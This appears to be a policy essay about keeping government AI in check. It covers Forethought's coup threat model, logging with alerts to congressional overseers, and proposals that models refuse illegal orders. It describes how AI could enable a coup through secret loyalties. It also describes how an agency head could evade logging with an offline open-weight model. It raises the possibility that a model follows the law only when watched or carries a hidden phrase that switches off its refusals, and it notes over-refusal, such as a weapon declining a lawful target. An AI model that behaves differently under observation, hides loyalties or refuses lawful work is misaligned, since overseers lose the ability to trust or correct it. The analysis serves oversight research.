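As Claude's constitution notes, an illegal seizure of power depends on people who may refuse to cooperate. In December 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during the president's brief attempt to impose martial law. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organization Forethought, argues that this check will weaken as AI systems replace the people who could refuse. In the extreme case, a commander could use military AI systems to take over a country. Forethought adds that making AI reliably obedient would not prevent this, because an obedient model could serve someone staging a coup.

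*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could openly deploy systems loyal to them alone. Someone could secretly build such loyalty into systems that seem to serve the state. Or a small group could gain exclusive access to models good enough to plan and carry out a coup.

The argument is fairly persuasive for a government that has automated much of its army and police. It is less urgent for current uses, in which people still approve strikes and make arrests, but the profiling project shows a milder version of the problem today. If each profile took four hours, 5,000 of them would occupy ten analysts for a year, and any of the ten might object or talk to a reporter. With a model, three people could finish much sooner, and the agency head could choose them for their loyalty.

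Forethought proposes that agencies log all their AI use and keep the logs as federal records. Software would search the logs for suspicious activity and alert an outside body, such as a congressional committee or the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. Forethought also wants to make it easier for national security employees to report misuse to Congress, and to give GAO more capacity to audit classified systems. Congress could add these measures to the annual defense and intelligence bills, which are more likely to pass than a separate AI law. For autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests requiring several people to authorize their use, restricting where they can operate, and limiting how much force one person can command.

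In the profiling case, the software might detect hundreds of prompts about opposition candidates and alert a committee whose members the agency head cannot dismiss. Claude Gov records risk scores, but they do not alert such a committee because only the government or its contractor can read them.

Forethought acknowledges that such rules could slow the adoption of AI and leave a democracy weaker against foreign rivals. It therefore prefers safeguards that barely reduce capability, and logging is probably one of them. A more serious problem is that the agency would run the system that monitors it. Its head could switch off the logging or tell employees to use an open-weight model on a separate computer. A complete log of a spy agency's prompts would also be a valuable target for foreign hackers.

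Agencies could reduce the security risk by keeping full logs on their own networks and sending out only the alerts and a regular count of prompts. An unexplained drop in the count would be a reason to investigate. This system would not detect the use of a model on a separate computer, but employees would have to transfer the agency's files to it, which would give others another chance to notice. Destroying the logs could be a crime if they were federal records.

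### Models that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model itself refuse illegal orders. The paper is mainly concerned with future AI agents that can do anything a person can do at a computer. It argues that in high-stakes government work, these agents should obey a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law, even when their users tell them not to. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that this extends an old principle of agency law, under which people who act for others must still follow the law themselves.

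Human officials may refuse an illegal order out of conscience, but also because they could go to prison or have to pay damages. Those penalties don't deter an AI agent. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a state prison warden who fakes a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, but if an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the civil rights statute allows suits only against a "person" and the state may be immune.

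*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests that Congress could enforce the proposal by funding only government AI agents that have passed a test of whether they follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues add that courts could cancel official decisions made by an agent that does not follow the law, and that Congress could let the agent's victims sue the federal government.

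A refusal by the model could stop the profiling before it began, even if no one outside the agency knew about it. A model that refused only unlawful tasks would also, in principle, meet the Pentagon's stated standard of "all lawful uses," because it would still perform every lawful task.

However, the employees could avoid a refusal by hiding the purpose of the work. They might ask for a summary of one donor's travel at a time, or describe the candidates as suspected foreign agents. An AI agent that handled the whole project would have more context than a chatbot answering separate questions, but a plausible lie could still work. But if the log contained a false claim that 40 candidates were foreign agents, the employees would find it hard to argue later that they had acted in good faith.

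Testing has a similar weakness, because O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan warn that a model might follow the law only while someone is watching, or contain a secret phrase that switches off its refusals. A model can also refuse too much. Participants in a 2025 workshop discussed an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target, endangering the soldiers who rely on it. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also reports the concern that people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. The original proposal partly avoids these problems by concentrating on the most important laws.

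### Who defines the law for the model

The law is often unclear, so someone has to decide what the model should treat as illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting the model rely on its own legal reasoning, but worry that it might act on eccentric conclusions. They find it more appealing for the model to predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences, such as the chance of bribing a judge or getting a pardon. But many rules that bind the executive never come before a court, so the model would sometimes have little to base a prediction on.

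A February 2025 executive order (govinfo, 2025) requires all executive branch employees to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. Clarke and Epps (2025) note in *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism* that the executive has long asserted a duty to interpret the Constitution for itself, and that the Supreme Court has acknowledged it. But Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* explains that earlier presidents rarely overruled their lawyers and accepted that legal advice would sometimes block what they wanted. It argues that the current administration has tried to remove that constraint by choosing lawyers for their loyalty.

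If a model had to accept whatever the executive's lawyers decided, an agency head would need only one compliant lawyer to approve profiling people for their political views. Ignoring those lawyers completely, however, would mean rejecting much honest, expert advice. Congress could reduce the problem by writing a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as bans on political profiling and on disobeying court orders. The model would then follow the agency's lawyers on everything else. This would cover the clearest abuses, though lawyers could still argue over whether an agency had targeted a protester for his views or for making a threat.

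The president might object that even a short list interferes with his constitutional power to interpret the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan believe there are good arguments against this objection, but they want stronger ones because the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad claims of presidential power. One argument is that Congress routinely decides what equipment it will pay for. Another is that a model's refusal would not prevent the president from acting on his own view of the law, since he could still order people to do the work.

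Relying on courts creates a different concentration of power. One district judge's ruling, even a mistaken one, could change how every government model behaved on the same day. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. Congress already sends some election cases to three-judge panels because the rulings need unusually wide public acceptance.

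A law-following model would also do harmful things that the law allows. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that laws written for people may be inadequate for actions that become harmful only at an AI system's speed and scale. If agency lawyers had a plausible argument that the agency could legally profile ten million residents from purchased data, the model might well do it. O'Keefe later acknowledged this limit and cited it as a reason for congressional approval, since Congress can consider risks that no statute mentions.

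### Secret and disputed legal opinions

Government users could also rely on legal opinions that a model on a classified network has had no access to and cannot check. After 2001, the Bush administration's lawyers secretly approved coercive interrogation, and the National Security Agency ran a surveillance program outside the governing statute. Johnsen (2007) notes that the public learned of both only through leaks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy Reigns at the DoJ Office of Legal Counsel*, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse read another secret opinion, which concluded that a president may depart from an executive order without issuing a new one. A model trained on the published orders could therefore be wrong about which rules the government was following.

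Suppose one of the three employees tells the model that the Justice Department has approved the profiling in a classified memo. If the model accepts such claims without proof, anyone can get past its refusals by inventing a memo, but if it always rejects them, it may block an urgent and lawful operation. The government could digitally sign genuine legal opinions so that the model can verify them, and automatically send copies to the intelligence committees. The agency head would then need a lawyer to sign an actual opinion, which a few members of Congress could read.

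A genuine legal opinion can still be wrong. A careful model would probably have helped the NSA collect Americans' phone records after 2006, because a secret court had accepted the government's interpretation of the law. Having the model predict how a court would rule would not have prevented this, since a court had already ruled. When a legal opinion is disputed, it might be better for the model to decide based on urgency. It could help stop an attack expected that evening and report the legal doubt afterward, but wait for an outside review before starting a months-long profiling project.

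Officials who rely in good faith on an official opinion have a reasonable claim not to be punished, even if the opinion is wrong. This makes a secret opinion valuable to the agency head, because it could make both employees and the model more likely to comply. Sending each opinion to Congress would make it harder to obtain one for that purpose.

### Whether refusal gives power to the developer

A model's refusals come from its developer's training, so a law-following model could seem to give Anthropic or OpenAI the veto that Hegseth refused to accept. A developer might interpret the law too strictly, build its own politics into the model, or secretly make the model loyal to the developer. Some participants at the 2025 workshop also feared that giving AI systems legal duties would draw attention away from the companies that build them.

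Under the proposal, elected lawmakers in Congress would write the list of prohibited acts, and the government would test whether the model followed it. A company's usage policy, by contrast, reflects what its executives think is right, and they can change it. The developer's role would be roughly that of a car manufacturer that has to install working brakes. The developer would still have some discretion, because no list settles every case and the testers might miss a hidden flaw. The government could limit this discretion by buying from several developers and comparing how their models respond to the same orders.

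Someone other than the developer and the agency would have to run the tests, or at least check them. An agency that tested its own model could choose easy questions, and one that trained its own open-weight model could remove the refusals. GAO could check the tests if it had the staff and clearances, or Congress could give the job to the research office O'Keefe proposes.

A statute could also help developers. Since the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, training a model to refuse military requests could be a ground for exclusion, so a developer that trains a government model to refuse illegal orders does so at its own risk. If Congress required the refusal, the Pentagon would find it much harder to call it a supply chain risk.
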